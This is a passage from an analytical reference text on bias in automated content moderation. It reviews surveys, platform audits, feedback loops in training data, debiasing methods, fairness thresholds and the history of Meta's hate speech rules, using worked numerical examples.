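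The law does not mention scores, Shapley values or faithfulness. But a reason that an LLM makes up afterwards is hard to reconcile with a duty to state the facts behind the decision. This duty is hard to enforce because a user who receives a plausible reason cannot test whether it is faithful. Testing it would require running the platform's software on altered versions of the comment.

Online platforms must also send their statements of reasons to the DSA Transparency Database, which anyone can search or analyse with software, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. In 2026 platforms were sending it about 21 million decisions a day. People could not write that many explanations individually, so nearly all must come from templates or software.

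Researchers can use the database to count how often platforms cite each ground and how often they decide without human involvement. The database does not contain the comments themselves, so researchers cannot check whether the reasons were right. If a platform's software removed the comment about the leaked email, the entry could record an automated removal for hate speech, but it would not show that the commenter was reporting somebody else's insult. Researchers also cannot compare wrongful removals between social groups, because the entries do not record which group a comment mentions or who wrote it.

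## Whether biased moderation reinforces stereotypes

A moderation system reinforces a stereotype if people believe it more firmly, or later software relies on it more, than they would have without the system. Critics who say this happens need four claims to be true:

1. Systems in use make more mistakes on comments by or about some groups.
2. Sites act on those mistakes.
3. As a result, some people stop speaking, or readers see different comments.
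4. That change strengthens stereotypes in readers, in the people silenced, or in later models.

Each claim depends on the ones before it, so doubts compound. Someone who is 80% sure of each of the four claims, assuming the earlier ones are true, should be only 41% sure of the conclusion (0.8⁴ = 0.41).

A moderation system could reinforce stereotypes either by missing an attack that repeats a stereotype to everyone who reads it or by wrongly removing a comment that might have contradicted one.

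### What users report

Most of the evidence for unequal errors comes from benchmarks. Live sites are harder to study because platforms hide most of the process when they remove content, as Thach, Mayworm and colleagues (2022) point out in *(In)visible moderation*.

For the first survey in *Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences*, Haimson, Delmonaco and colleagues (2021) asked 909 Americans whether a social media site had taken down their content or account in the past year for reasons they disagreed with. Transgender people reported content removals more often than cisgender people (46% against 26%), and conservatives more often than moderates (34% against 25%). Black and white participants did not differ significantly on content removals, but more Black participants reported losing an account (16% against 10%).

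Participants in a second survey attributed 68% of content removals to the platform and about 23% to another user acting as a moderator. They could not know whether a person or a program at the platform had made the decision. The survey question also left out removals that people accepted, so a group that disputes more decisions would seem to lose more content.

Haimson and colleagues also cite press reports of a 2019 internal Facebook test of proposed rules for automatically disabling Instagram accounts. Under those rules, Black users were 50% more likely than white users to lose their accounts. Managers halted the research and later introduced similar rules without testing them for racial bias.

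### Unequal rule-breaking

A group can also lose more content because its members break the rules more often. *Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (Mosleh, 2024) reports on 9,000 Twitter users who had posted hashtags supporting Donald Trump or Joe Biden before the 2020 US election. Nine months later, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group. But the Trump group had also shared four times as many links to low-quality news sites. That difference remained when politically balanced groups of ordinary people, rather than fact-checkers, rated the sites.

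*Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2025) reports a similar imbalance on X. Of the posts that users who normally disagree with one another had marked as misleading, 2.3 times as many were by Republicans as by Democrats.

Moderation software can have the same error rates for two groups and still flag one group's comments for removal much more often. Suppose 1% of one group's comments and 3% of another's break the rules. In both groups, the software catches 80% of the violations and wrongly flags 1% of the acceptable comments. It then flags 1.79% of comments from the first group and 3.37% from the second, almost twice the rate. An acceptable comment has the same 1% chance of being flagged in either group, so the software is not biased in the sense this reference uses.

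The political studies concern misinformation and do not show that Black or transgender users break rules more often than others. In the second survey by Haimson and colleagues, 207 conservative, transgender or Black people who had lost content or an account described what had happened. The table shows the share of each group that mentioned each kind of removed content. Some people belong to more than one group.

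| Removed content | Conservative (70) | Transgender (66) | Black (100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly false information | 20.0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| Content removed as "adult" that seemed to follow the rules | 2.9% | 21.2% | 8.0% |
| Criticism of a dominant group, such as men or white people | 1.4% | 15.2% | 7.0% |
| Descriptions of racism, or posts about racial justice | 1.4% | 6.1% | 11.0% |

Conservative participants mostly described removals of content that broke a rule, such as false claims about Covid-19. One complained that Facebook had banned him for writing that he hated LGBT people. Transgender participants lost links to educational material about surgery, and one lost a post announcing that he was transgender. Black participants lost posts about racism, which fits the finding by Lee and colleagues that software and human users both flag accounts of racism too often.

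Rule-breaking therefore seems to explain much of what happened to the conservatives and less of what happened to the other two groups. Some cases are debatable, though. One transgender participant wrote "Men are trash" about a sexual assault. Haimson and colleagues call such posts a grey area, but a site that protects both sexes equally could remove them and still be consistent.

The evidence is also limited. Each of the largest figures in the table represents 10 to 14 people, and the researchers usually had to judge a post from its author's description. The researchers disclose that they are all politically liberal and that none of them is Black. Many of the removals involved images rather than comments.

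### How often platforms act on hate speech

A biased score can do harm only if the site acts on it. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) suggests that Twitter largely ignored such scores. The study used 540,000 tweets from a single day in September 2022, in samples representing eight languages and four countries, and trained native speakers labeled them. Five months later, 80% of the hateful tweets were still online.

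Hateful tweets were only about 2.6 percentage points more likely to disappear than other tweets, and the true difference could be zero. Some of the missing tweets had probably disappeared for unrelated reasons, such as users deleting them. If Twitter rarely removed real hate speech, it probably also removed few tweets wrongly under its hate speech rules.

Twitter enforced other rules much more strictly than its rules against hate speech. Compared with neutral tweets, scams were 29 percentage points more likely to disappear, and adult content was 17 points more likely. Transgender participants in the survey often had posts removed under rules on adult content, so weak enforcement against hate speech would not have protected them from those removals.

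Missed attacks, on the other hand, can cause harm without any action by the site. Who sees them may also depend on language. Tonneau and colleagues simulated moderation on X, with software ranking tweets and the number of moderators X reported reviewing those at the top of the list. This prevented a meaningful share of exposure to hate in English, French and German, but hardly any in Arabic, Spanish or Portuguese.

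The audit covers one platform before LLMs took over much of the work. Meta now uses LLMs for about half of the requests that once went to human reviewers, so software errors there may lead to action more often.

### Coded spelling and self-censorship

People who expect software to remove certain words often avoid them. On TikTok, users write "unalive" for "kill", "seggs" for "sex" and "le dollar bean" (from the spelling "le$bian") for "lesbian". In a 2022 poll, nearly a third of American social media users said they had used emojis or alternative phrases to get around moderation. TikTok creators have told interviewers that constantly inventing new codes makes them feel less authentic.

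Haimson and colleagues cite reports of Black activists who use slang and emojis to discuss racism on Facebook and keep spare accounts in case they lose one. One participant in their own study believed that Facebook penalised critical remarks about "yt people" as well as "white people", so the coded spelling no longer seemed to protect users. Another said that after a removal they had "found a safer platform".

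These habits show that people change what they write, but they don't show that the software would have removed the original wording. TikTok says its users' fears are misplaced, and people can censor themselves because of a rumour. Abusive users also use codes, such as "Austrian painter" for Hitler, so coded language by itself doesn't show that moderation has treated anyone unfairly.

Coded spelling could still make a classifier more biased. Suppose 1,000 comments contain the word "lesbian" and 100 of them (10%) are abusive. If the writers of half the 900 harmless comments switch to "le dollar bean" and the abusive writers do not, 100 of the 550 comments that still contain "lesbian" (18%) are abusive. A classifier trained on the new comments would treat "lesbian" as a stronger sign of abuse, which would give harmless writers another reason to avoid the word.

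A recommendation system may produce a similar effect without flagging anything. *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities* (2024) gives the example of a system that learns to show fewer videos by LGBTQ+ creators because similar videos have attracted hostile reactions, which would let hostile viewers limit the creators' audience.

### Two trials on Nextdoor

The best evidence that filtering may leave participation unchanged comes from Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports two randomised trials with 100,000 users each. In the first, a slow filter that depended on user reports cut views of offensive comments by 12%. In the second, the site hid from half of the users any post or comment with a Perspective toxicity score of at least 0.70. Views of offensive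 posts fell by 95% and views of offensive comments by about 70%.

The filter clearly changed what people saw, but users in both trials visited just as often and wrote just as many posts and comments, offensive or not. The researchers could have detected even very small changes.

This result is weaker evidence about silencing than it seems. The trials compared people who saw a filtered feed with people who saw everything. They did not compare authors whose posts the site hid with authors whose posts it left alone. The site also did not tell authors when it hid their posts, so those who never noticed could not react.

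Grüning and Katsaros cite a similar finding from research on Facebook by Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West. People were less likely to post similar comments later if Facebook removed their comment and notified them, but hiding comments without a notice had no significant effect. A mistaken notice could likewise discourage people from describing racism.

Offensive posts were also rare on Nextdoor. Users without the filter saw about one for every 1,700 posts they viewed, so removing nearly all of them changed the average feed little. The trials did not measure what people thought of their neighbours, and the results do not show whether the filter hid some groups' harmless posts more often than others'.

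### Effects on readers

Hateful comments that stay online can influence the people who read them. *Exposure to hate in online and traditional media* (Madriaza, Hassan and colleagues, 2025) combines the results of 55 studies published up to 2021. It reports effects as *d*, the difference between the groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary.

In experiments, exposure to hateful material made attitudes towards the targeted groups more negative (*d* = 0.41). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person exposed to it was more negative than about 66% of those who were not. The effect on stereotypes was smaller (*d* = 0.28, or about 61%), but its confidence interval runs from just below zero to 0.59, so the true effect could be anywhere from nothing to fairly large. The review found no increase in support for hateful content or political violence.

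*Exposure to hate speech deteriorates neurocognitive mechanisms* reports a brain-scan experiment in which participants read comments laid out like an internet forum. Some saw attacks on Arab and Muslim immigrants, while others saw equally bad-tempered remarks about politics or the economy, so that the effect of hate could be separated from that of rudeness. Reading the hateful comments weakened the brain's response to other people's pain. This loss of empathy may make prejudice easier, but it is not itself a stereotype.

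#### A null result from India

Kalra (2025), in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, reports a much larger experiment on a video platform in India. For two million users, the platform replaced personalised recommendations with randomly chosen posts, while six million others kept their usual feed. Over a month, users with the random feed saw 27% fewer toxic political posts and shared 20% fewer. This category was chosen to capture attacks on the country's Muslim minority. In a survey of more than 8,000 users, political attitudes did not differ between the two groups, and the survey was precise enough to rule out a difference of five percentage points.

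The average combines opposite changes. People who had seen the largest number of toxic posts before the experiment saw about half as many during it, but people who had seen the fewest saw 13 a month instead of 10. If exposure affects attitudes, some people may have become less prejudiced while others became more so. The random feed also changed everything else people saw, and they spent 35% less time on the platform, so the experiment did not isolate the effect of toxic posts.

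The laboratory results and those from Kalra's experiment can both be right. Laboratory studies show people a lot of hateful content at once and usually question them soon afterwards, while the average user in Kalra's experiment saw about five fewer toxic posts in a month. Attacks that moderation misses probably matter more in a forum where they are common than on a site where they are rare.

#### The reader's task

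The reader's task may matter as well. Munzert, Traunmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Citizen preferences for online hate speech regulation*, asked 2,622 people in Germany and the US to judge invented social media posts, most of which people found hateful. Some answered questions about their own views before judging the posts, and others afterwards. Germans who had already judged the posts were five percentage points less likely to agree with an anti-Muslim statement than those who had not. People asked to look for hate may read it more critically than people scrolling for fun.

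#### What readers miss

All of these experiments concern hateful material that people see. None tested whether removing harmless comments by members of a group changes what readers believe about that group. The idea that wrongful removals strengthen readers' stereotypes therefore rests on the argument that people who hear less from a group have fewer chances to correct false beliefs about it. This is plausible, but the size of the effect would depend on how many comments are removed and whether readers meet members of the group elsewhere.

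### Effects on the people silenced

People could also come to believe a stereotype about themselves if a site repeatedly labels their speech abusive or obscene. The survey by Haimson and colleagues gives little sign of this. The participant who lost his post about being transgender said the removal reminded him that "trans people don't get a place on social media", and another objected that transgender bodies "aren't inherently pornographic". Both blamed the platform and rejected its judgement of them.

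Conservative participants drew a similar conclusion about their own removals, and 10 of the 70 accused platforms of anti-conservative bias. So removals appear to cause distrust whether or not they are justified. Distrust can do harm by driving people away from a site, but it differs from accepting the stereotype. The survey had no questions about participants' beliefs about their own group, so its results don't rule out subtler effects.

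### Filtered training data

Developers use Perspective and other toxicity classifiers to filter the text they train LLMs on. If the filter removes harmless text by or about a minority, the LLM learns less from that group's own words.

The damage depends on how many mistakes the filter makes, as well as on how unequal they are. Suppose a developer has 10,000 texts in each of two dialects, and 2% of the texts in each are toxic. If the filter wrongly removes 1% of the harmless texts in one dialect and 2% in the other, 9,702 harmless texts remain in the first and 9,604 in the second, a difference of about 1%.

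The second case in the table uses false positive rates close to those that Sap and colleagues measured in 2019 for white-aligned and African American English.

| Harmless texts wrongly removed | Harmless texts left | Toxic texts left | Toxic share of what is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 8,918 | 40 | 0.45% |
| 46% | 5,292 | 40 | 0.75% |

Before the developer cleans the data, the texts in the two dialects are equally toxic. The filter removes the same number of toxic texts in both dialects, but it also discards nearly half of the harmless texts in one of them. The remaining text in that dialect is therefore about 1.7 times as toxic as the remaining text in the other.

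Those rates come from tweets that contained terms linked to hate speech, so a filter would probably remove a smaller share of ordinary web text. Still, according to research Haq and Saldías cite, such filters are one reason training datasets contain so little African American English.

A shortage of text in a dialect would make a model worse at understanding it. It could also make the model more prejudiced, because with fewer texts by members of a group, the model has to learn more about them from outsiders, whose writing may contain stereotypes. But the filter also removes many of the crudest insults, which could make the model less prejudiced. A direct test would train one model on filtered text and another on the same text unfiltered, then compare the stereotypes in their answers.

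### The data loop

A site can also train its next classifier on the current one's decisions. Suppose two groups, A and B, each post 100,000 comments, and 2% of each group's comments break the rules. The current classifier catches 80% of the violations in both groups, but it wrongly flags 1% of A's acceptable comments and 2% of B's.

| | Group A | Group B | B compared with A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments that break the rules | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1.00 |
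| Correct flags | 1,600 | 1,600 | 1.00 |
| Wrong flags | 980 | 1,960 | 2.00 |
| All flags | 2,580 | 3,560 | 1.38 |
| Flags left if reviewers overturn 90% of the wrong ones | 1,698 | 1,796 | 1.06 |

The flag rates are 2.58% for group A and 3.56% for group B. A model that treats every flag as a correct label will therefore estimate that group B is 1.38 times as toxic as group A, although both break the rules equally often. The software has then produced a stereotype of group B as unusually abusive, without any prejudiced annotator.

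If the new model copied these labels exactly, it would again flag 2.58% of comments from A and 3.56% from B, so the gap would persist but not grow. It could grow if the model used the group itself as evidence. In the flagged data, the odds that a comment is toxic are 1.39 times as high for B as for A. A comment that would score 0.45 if it came from A has odds of 0.45 / 0.55 = 0.82. If it came from B, multiplying by 1.39 would give odds of 1.14, or a score of 0.53. At a threshold of 0.5, the site would publish the comment if it came from A and flag it if it came from B.

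Human review nearly closes the gap if it works equally well for both groups. If reviewers overturned 90% of the wrong flags, group B would seem only 1.06 times as toxic, and the same borderline comment would score 0.46.

Unequal review could be worse than no review. If reviewers overturned 90% of the wrong flags for group A but only 50% for group B, 1,698 flags would remain for A and 2,580 for B. Group B would then seem 1.52 times as toxic as group A, compared with 1.38 times without review. This could happen if reviewers understood group A's dialect but not group B's.

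The feedback loop depends on how a site gets its labels. An LLM that judges comments by a written policy does not need the site's old flags, although it may have learned bias from other training data. Meta trained its moderation LLMs on reviewers' past decisions, so its risk depends on whether those reviewers corrected mistakes equally well for every group.

### The alternatives to biased software

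Replacing software with people would not remove the bias. In the experiment by Munzert and colleagues, participants judged attacks more harshly when they shared the target's politics and more leniently when they shared the attacker's. The estimated difference was about 10 points on a 100-point scale of hatefulness. The effect was stronger in the US and not significant in Germany, and participants showed no similar favouritism by gender. The participants were members of the public, so trained moderators might do better.

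*SoK* (2022), a review of research on moderation, cites one study in which users considered human moderators less biased than algorithms and another that found the opposite. Both studies measured users' perceptions rather than moderation errors.

If a hundred moderators have different prejudices, some of their mistakes cancel out, while a single classifier repeats the same mistake on every comment. The moderators lose this advantage if most of them share a prejudice. A classifier is easier to examine, however, because no moderator could complete a word-swap test with thousands of sentences.

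Doing without moderation is harder to defend, because abuse spreads stereotypes directly. *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*, by the internet rights campaign group APC, describes how anti-Muslim propaganda circulated on Facebook before and during riots in Sri Lanka in 2018 that reportedly killed three people. According to consultants hired by the company, Facebook had only two people to review content in Sinhala, the majority language. Facebook later apologised for its role. This case cannot show how much of the violence the posts caused, but it suggests that leaving abuse online can be dangerous too.

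APC also cites the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which found that derogatory terms for gay men became 58% more common on X after the company cut its safety teams, and those for transgender people 62% more common. Some of the increase could be reclaimed slurs or complaints about abuse, because a word count, like a word filter, can't distinguish these from attacks. But such comments would have to account for most of the increase to undermine the finding.

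These examples weaken the argument against moderation more than the argument against biased moderation. If hateful comments teach readers stereotypes, software protects a group less when it misses attacks on that group more often than attacks on others.

Human moderators also need software to find the abuse. On average across the eight languages in the Twitter audit, 0.29% of tweets were hateful, so someone who read 1,000 random tweets would find about three hateful ones. Tonneau and colleagues found that the best classifiers placed about half of the hateful tweets among the 3.2% with the highest scores. A moderator who read 1,000 tweets from that 3.2% would find about 45 hateful ones. But if classifiers consistently give lower scores to attacks on some groups, moderators will reach those attacks last, or not at all.

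## Ways to reduce bias and what they cost

Site operators can reduce differences in error rates between groups by changing the software's training examples, how they combine annotators' opinions, the thresholds or the written rules. They can also ask the affected groups to help build the system.

### Changing the training data

Dixon and colleagues reduced identity-term bias by adding harmless examples to the training data. In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021), Zhou, Sap and colleagues tested three other methods on 86,000 tweets from the 2018 collection, whose labels are biased against African American English (AAE).

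The first method is filtering. The researchers train a trial classifier on all the tweets and track its confidence in each tweet's label. A single word is often enough to label the easy tweets, so the researchers keep only the hardest third and train a new classifier on those.

The second method is meant to make the classifier rely less on known signals of toxicity. The researchers train a simple model that counts only listed swear words, slurs and identity terms. They then train the main classifier alongside it and calculate the error from the two models' combined score. If a toxic tweet contains a swear word, the simple model gets it right, so the error is small and the main classifier learns little from it. The main classifier learns more from tweets that the simple model gets wrong, such as friendly ones with swearing. After training, the researchers discard the simple model. In another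 version, the simple model uses a tweet's estimated dialect instead of the listed words.

The third method changes the labels. GPT-3 translated AAE tweets that had been labelled toxic into white-aligned English. If a classifier rated the new version harmless, the researchers relabelled the original as harmless, which changed 954 of 8,260 labels.

With the penalty on listed words, the classifier wrongly flagged 44.6% of harmless tweets with swearing, down from 64.7%. But it wrongly flagged 11.2% of harmless tweets with identity terms such as "gay", up from 10.2%. Accuracy fell from 94.2% to 90.4%, though part of that drop may come from reduced bias, because the test labels share the bias of the training labels.

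The methods aimed at dialect achieved less. The last three columns of this table cover tweets by people who stated their race in a survey.

| Training data or method | Harmless AAE tweets flagged | Tweets by African Americans flagged | Tweets by white people flagged | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tweets, unchanged | 16.8% | 12.6% | 7.2% | 1.74 |
| Penalty on dialect | 16.1% | 12.6% | 7.5% | 1.67 |
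| Random third of the tweets | 16.7% | 13.2% | 8.3% | 1.60 |
| Hardest third of the tweets | 13.7% | 11.7% | 6.4% | 1.84 |
| Relabelled tweets | 12.7% | 10.6% | 6.9% | 1.53 |

Filtering the training data reduced wrong flags on harmless tweets in African American English (AAE). But in the survey tweets, it cut flags by about 12% for white people and only about 7% for African Americans, so the ratio of African American to white flag rates rose. Discarding two-thirds of the training data at random lowered that ratio more than the penalty on dialect did.

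Filtering and penalties work best when the labels are right and the misleading pattern is an accident of how researchers collected the data. With AAE, the labels are part of the problem. If annotators called a harmless AAE tweet toxic, a classifier that ignores dialect is still trained to reproduce that label and will learn to use other features that predict it. Relabelling corrects the label, so the classifier no longer learns the annotators' mistake.

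Zhou and colleagues conclude that correcting labels works better than debiasing a model trained on bad ones. Their experiment supports this only modestly. African Americans probably wrote about 1,100 of the 12,000 tweets used to test flag rates, and relabelling spared them roughly 22 flags. The procedure could change the labels on tweets in African American English only from toxic to harmless, so even careless relabelling would have lowered the flag rate. When three of the researchers checked 50 of the changes, they agreed with 84% on average.

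The researchers warn against using the method on a real site, partly because GPT-3's training data probably contained little African American English (AAE). They recommend having AAE speakers label the tweets, which costs more. Telling ordinary annotators about a tweet's dialect is cheaper, and it made them less likely to call AAE offensive.

### Choosing whose judgement counts

Better labels do not settle cases where people disagree for good reasons. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) proposes keeping every annotator's opinion and letting a site's operator decide whose opinions count. It uses the ratings from Kumar and colleagues' survey, in which five people scored each of 107,620 comments from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic).

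The system works in five steps:

1. A model learns to predict how each annotator would rate a comment, much as a film service predicts what a customer will like. It uses the text, the annotator's past ratings, and details such as gender, race and politics.
2. The operator describes a jury of 12, for example six women and six men, with four Black members.
3. For each new comment, the program picks annotators at random to fill those seats, predicts their ratings and takes the average.
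4. It repeats this with 100 juries of the same make-up and uses the median of their averages, so a few badly predicted jurors have little effect.
5. If the result is at least 1 ("slightly toxic"), the comment counts as toxic. The operator can also see how many juries disagreed and how each juror voted.

Consider "Funny how clean the street got once those families moved out." Suppose the model predicts a rating of 2.5 from members of the group the writer means and 0.4 from everybody else. With two members of the group on the jury, the average is

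(2 × 2.5 + 10 × 0.4) / 12 = 0.75

and the comment stays up. With four members it is 1.1, and the site flags the comment. The program can search for the smallest change of jury that would reverse a verdict, which here means giving two more seats to the group. An operator can also vary the jury by subject, for instance by adding women when a comment is about women's rights.

The model's predictions of individual ratings were off by an average of 0.61 points on comments it had not seen, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier, which gives one score for everyone. The improvement was greatest for Black annotators, for whom the average error fell from 1.12 to 0.65. A version that knew only which groups people belonged to was off by 0.81, so about two-thirds of the improvement came from learning about individuals. This fits the finding by Sap and colleagues that people's beliefs affect their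 ratings more than their race does. It also means that filling seats by race or gender gives only rough control over which opinions are represented.

Gordon and colleagues then asked moderators from Discord and Reddit to design juries for an imaginary platform. In the 16 juries they could analyse, the share of non-white members was 2.9 times that among the original annotators, who were 74% white. On average, the juries reversed 13.6% of the standard classifier's decisions, mostly on comments that annotators had disagreed about.

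Not all of those reversals came from the choice of jurors, because the jury system and the standard classifier are different models. Gomez and colleagues found that even two versions of the same classifier disagreed on 8.3% of comments. A fairer comparison would have run the same jury system with the original mix of annotators. The study shows only that the new decisions were closer to the opinions of the people the moderators had chosen, not that they were better.

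An operator can choose jurors badly, or choose ones who share the operator's prejudices. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a jury of racists would produce a racist classifier. They also worry that platforms could blame the jury for unpopular decisions, and that the data could reveal annotators' private details, such as their sexual orientation. The program also has to guess more about people when it has few similar people to learn from, and the test data included only 54 conservative Hispanic men. No juror sees the comment, so the software can misjudge what a group's members think even when the group has four seats on the jury.

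### Separate thresholds

A site can set a different threshold for each group without changing its classifier. It first has to decide which rates should be equal across groups, because several reasonable measures of fairness conflict.

Suppose two groups of users each post 100,000 comments. In both groups, the software catches 80% of the comments that break the rules and wrongly flags 1% of the acceptable ones.

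| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of comments that break the rules | 1% | 3% |
| Correct flags | 800 | 2,400 |
| Wrong flags | 990 | 970 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 45% | 71% |

The software meets a standard called equality of odds, which requires equal false positive and false negative rates. But its flags are wrong more often than not for people in group A and usually right for people in group B, so it is unfair to group A by the standard of equal precision. *Reading Between the Demographic Lines* (2020) applies equality of odds to comments with and without identity terms.

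The cause is arithmetic. If *r* is the recall, *f* the false positive rate and *q* the share of comments that break the rules, then

precision = rq / (rq + f(1 − q))

If recall (*r*) and the false positive rate (*f*) are the same for both groups, precision is higher in the group that breaks the rules more often (the larger *q*). Recall, false positive rate and precision can all be equal across the groups only if both break the rules equally often, or if the software makes no wrong flags or catches nothing. To give group A a precision of 71% at the same recall, the software could make only 323 wrong flags there, a false positive rate of 0.33%, which is a third of the rate for B.

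*From Soft Classifiers to Hard Decisions* (2018) proves that, under certain conditions, separate thresholds for each group can make precision equal across groups. The site would raise the threshold for group A until 71% of the flags on that group's comments were correct. It would then catch fewer of group A's violations, so the people targeted by those violations would be less protected.

Equalising false positive rates can mean treating the group that posts more abuse more leniently. Suppose the scores are calibrated, so that 60% of comments with a score of 0.6 break the rules, whoever wrote them. Groups A and B each post 10,000 comments. One hundred of A's and 300 of B's score 0.6, and the rest are plainly harmless and score 0. A threshold of 0.5 would wrongly flag 40 of A's comments, or 0.4% of its acceptable ones, and 120 of B's, or 1.2%. To make the rates equal, the site would have to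 publish two-thirds of B's comments with a score of 0.6 while flagging all of A's.

*Fairness On The Ground* (2021), a paper from Facebook, gives this as one reason the company did not make equal error rates its standard for moderation. Another reason is that harmless messages such as "Happy birthday!" lower a group's false positive rate. If group B posted 20,000 birthday greetings, its rate would drop from 1.2% to 0.4% and match group A's, even though the site would treat all other comments as before.

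*Fairness in machine learning* (2020), a philosophical paper, argues that fairness requires calibration and that unequal false positive rates are not unfair in themselves. It accepts separate thresholds if a mistake harms one group more than another. If a site's operators think removing a comment describing racism does twice as much harm as missing an attack, the rule for choosing a threshold gives 0.67 for such comments, instead of the 0.5 it gives when the harms are equal.

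This argument holds only if the scores are calibrated for each group, and a classifier trained on biased labels can look calibrated when researchers check it against labels with the same bias. *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (2026) adds that human review also depends on calibration. If software gives wrong scores with high confidence for one group's comments and scores with low confidence for another's, moderators will see and correct only the second group's errors.

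Separate thresholds also require the site to sort comments by group. A list of identity terms can sort them by the group they mention, but it misses coded attacks. Sorting them by the author's group would mean asking users for their race or sexuality, or guessing it.

Thresholds for each community avoid that problem. Gordon and colleagues report an earlier finding, based on Kumar's ratings, that shifting the score up or down by a fixed amount for each annotator predicted individual opinions far better than a single score did. This has the same effect as giving each reader a personal threshold. A forum could do something similar for its members, but it would need to know where to set the threshold. Hartmann and colleagues recommend that companies selling scores give customers better guidance on this. Even a well-chosen threshold cannot flag an attack without also flagging any harmless comment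 that scores higher.

### Ranking attacks by the group they target

Facebook (now Meta) tried two opposite ways to reduce bias in its hate speech rules. For years it treated all races and both sexes alike, and in 2020 it began to treat attacks on some groups as worse than attacks on others.

Angwin and Grassegger (2017), in *Facebook's secret censorship rules protect white men from hate speech*, used internal documents to describe the earlier approach. One training slide had a question for moderators about which group the rules protected: female drivers, black children or white men. The answer was white men, because race and sex were protected characteristics but age and driving were not, and a group lost most of its protection if any part of its description was unprotected.

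The same logic explained two decisions that looked inconsistent. Facebook left up a US congressman's post calling for the killing of "radicalized" Muslims because it targeted only some Muslims. It deleted the activist Didi Delgado's post "All white people are racist" and disabled her account for seven days.

The law professor Danielle Citron objected that such rules "protect the people who least need it". Facebook replied that it wanted one standard for the whole world. Meta has since closed the gap shown in the slide by protecting age when a comment mentions it together with another protected characteristic.

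Applying the same rules to every group also led to very uneven removals. According to documents that Dwoskin, Tiku and Timberg obtained for the *Washington Post*, contemptuous remarks about white people and men at one point made up about 90% of the hate speech subject to removal. Yet 55% of the content that users reported as most harmful in 2019 attacked Black people, Muslims, Jews or LGBTQ people.

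These percentages do not prove that the software made more mistakes on some groups. Remarks such as "men are pigs" are common, so software that enforced neutral rules perfectly could still remove many of them. But Facebook's researchers also found that the software consistently missed the most derogatory racist content, partly because Facebook had barred it from automatically deleting many slurs to avoid removing reclaimed uses, which it could not recognise.

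The researchers asked more than 10,000 users to rate 75 examples of hate speech. Of the ten examples users rated worst, five attacked Black people and two attacked LGBTQ people. The researchers then proposed that software automatically delete hate speech only if it targeted people who were Black, Jewish, Muslim, LGBTQ or of more than one race. The software would still delete direct threats against anyone, and users could report everything else.

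Executives rejected most of the plan in February 2020. Some feared that it protected too few groups, since the software would no longer delete attacks on women or Mexicans. A document prepared for one executive also warned of objections from "conservative partners".

Facebook did approve a narrower change, according to *Facebook will start policing anti-Black hate speech more aggressively than anti-White comments* (Dwoskin, Tiku and Kelly, 2020). The company scored types of attack by severity, so that "Gay people are disgusting" ranked above "Men are pigs". Contemptuous remarks about white people, men and Americans still broke the rules, but the software stopped deleting them automatically, so it deleted about 10,000 fewer posts a day.

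The change could help people who describe racism, because their posts often criticise white people. Some Black users had learned to write "wipipo" for "white people" to avoid removal. But nobody outside the company can tell how many of the 10,000 posts described discrimination and how many were insults. Some Black users said removals were becoming more frequent even after the project had begun. The approved part did little by itself to catch more attacks on minorities, and people familiar with the debate told the *Post* that it was a half-measure.

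The legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy raised the opposite objection in *Facebook Discriminating Against Whites, Males, Americans in Its "Hate Speech" Policy*. It argued that the new policy openly treated speech about different races and sexes unequally, and that the report gave few details of the bias the policy was meant to correct. The later documents supply some of those details but do not answer the objection to unequal treatment. People who think fairness means applying the same rule to the same words will reject any ranking of groups, while those who think it means protecting everyone equally from harm may accept one if attacks on some groups do more damage.

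Even on the second view, one worldwide ranking is hard to justify, because a group can be powerful in one country and vulnerable in another. Hindus, for example, are the majority in India and a minority in Bangladesh.

Meta currently ranks attacks mainly by their content. The more serious tier includes slurs and comparisons with animals, and the less serious tier includes insults and calls for exclusion. As written, the rules put "Men are pigs" in the more serious tier and "Gay people are disgusting" at most in the less serious one, the reverse of the 2020 order. It is unclear from the published policy which kind of attack the software looks for first. The policy also treats groups differently, since it allows users to call people mentally ill because of their gender or sexual orientation.

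In January 2025 Meta also reduced automated enforcement for everyone, under the slogan "More Speech and Fewer Mistakes". Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* summarises a report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which found that threats and hate speech rose sharply afterwards. The researchers also point to Meta's looser rules and to users seeing more political content, so less automation may explain only part of the rise.

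### Building systems with minorities

Members of a local minority can explain harms that a worldwide policy does not cover. For *Mod-Guide*, Das, Alam and colleagues (2026) worked with 11 Hindus and 11 members of the Chakma, an Indigenous people in Bangladesh. Over a month, the participants collected 132 examples of speech that they found insensitive but the Bengali Muslim majority often considered harmless. They explained each example using scripture, human rights documents or their own experience.

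The researchers put the examples and explanations into a searchable collection. When a user enters a comment, the program finds the most similar passages and adds them to GPT-4's prompt. GPT-4 then explains how the comment might hurt someone and usually suggests another wording. The user can choose GPT-4's role, such as a teacher, a mediator or a judge. Communities can add or correct an explanation without retraining the model.

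In one example, a Muslim user mocked people guarding Hindu temples and offered to help break the idols. In its mediator role, Mod-Guide generated an explanation that the post showed disrespect for worshippers and a suggestion to write about mutual respect instead. The suggestion is polite, but it replaces the user's opinion with a different one, so someone who meant the original is unlikely to accept it.

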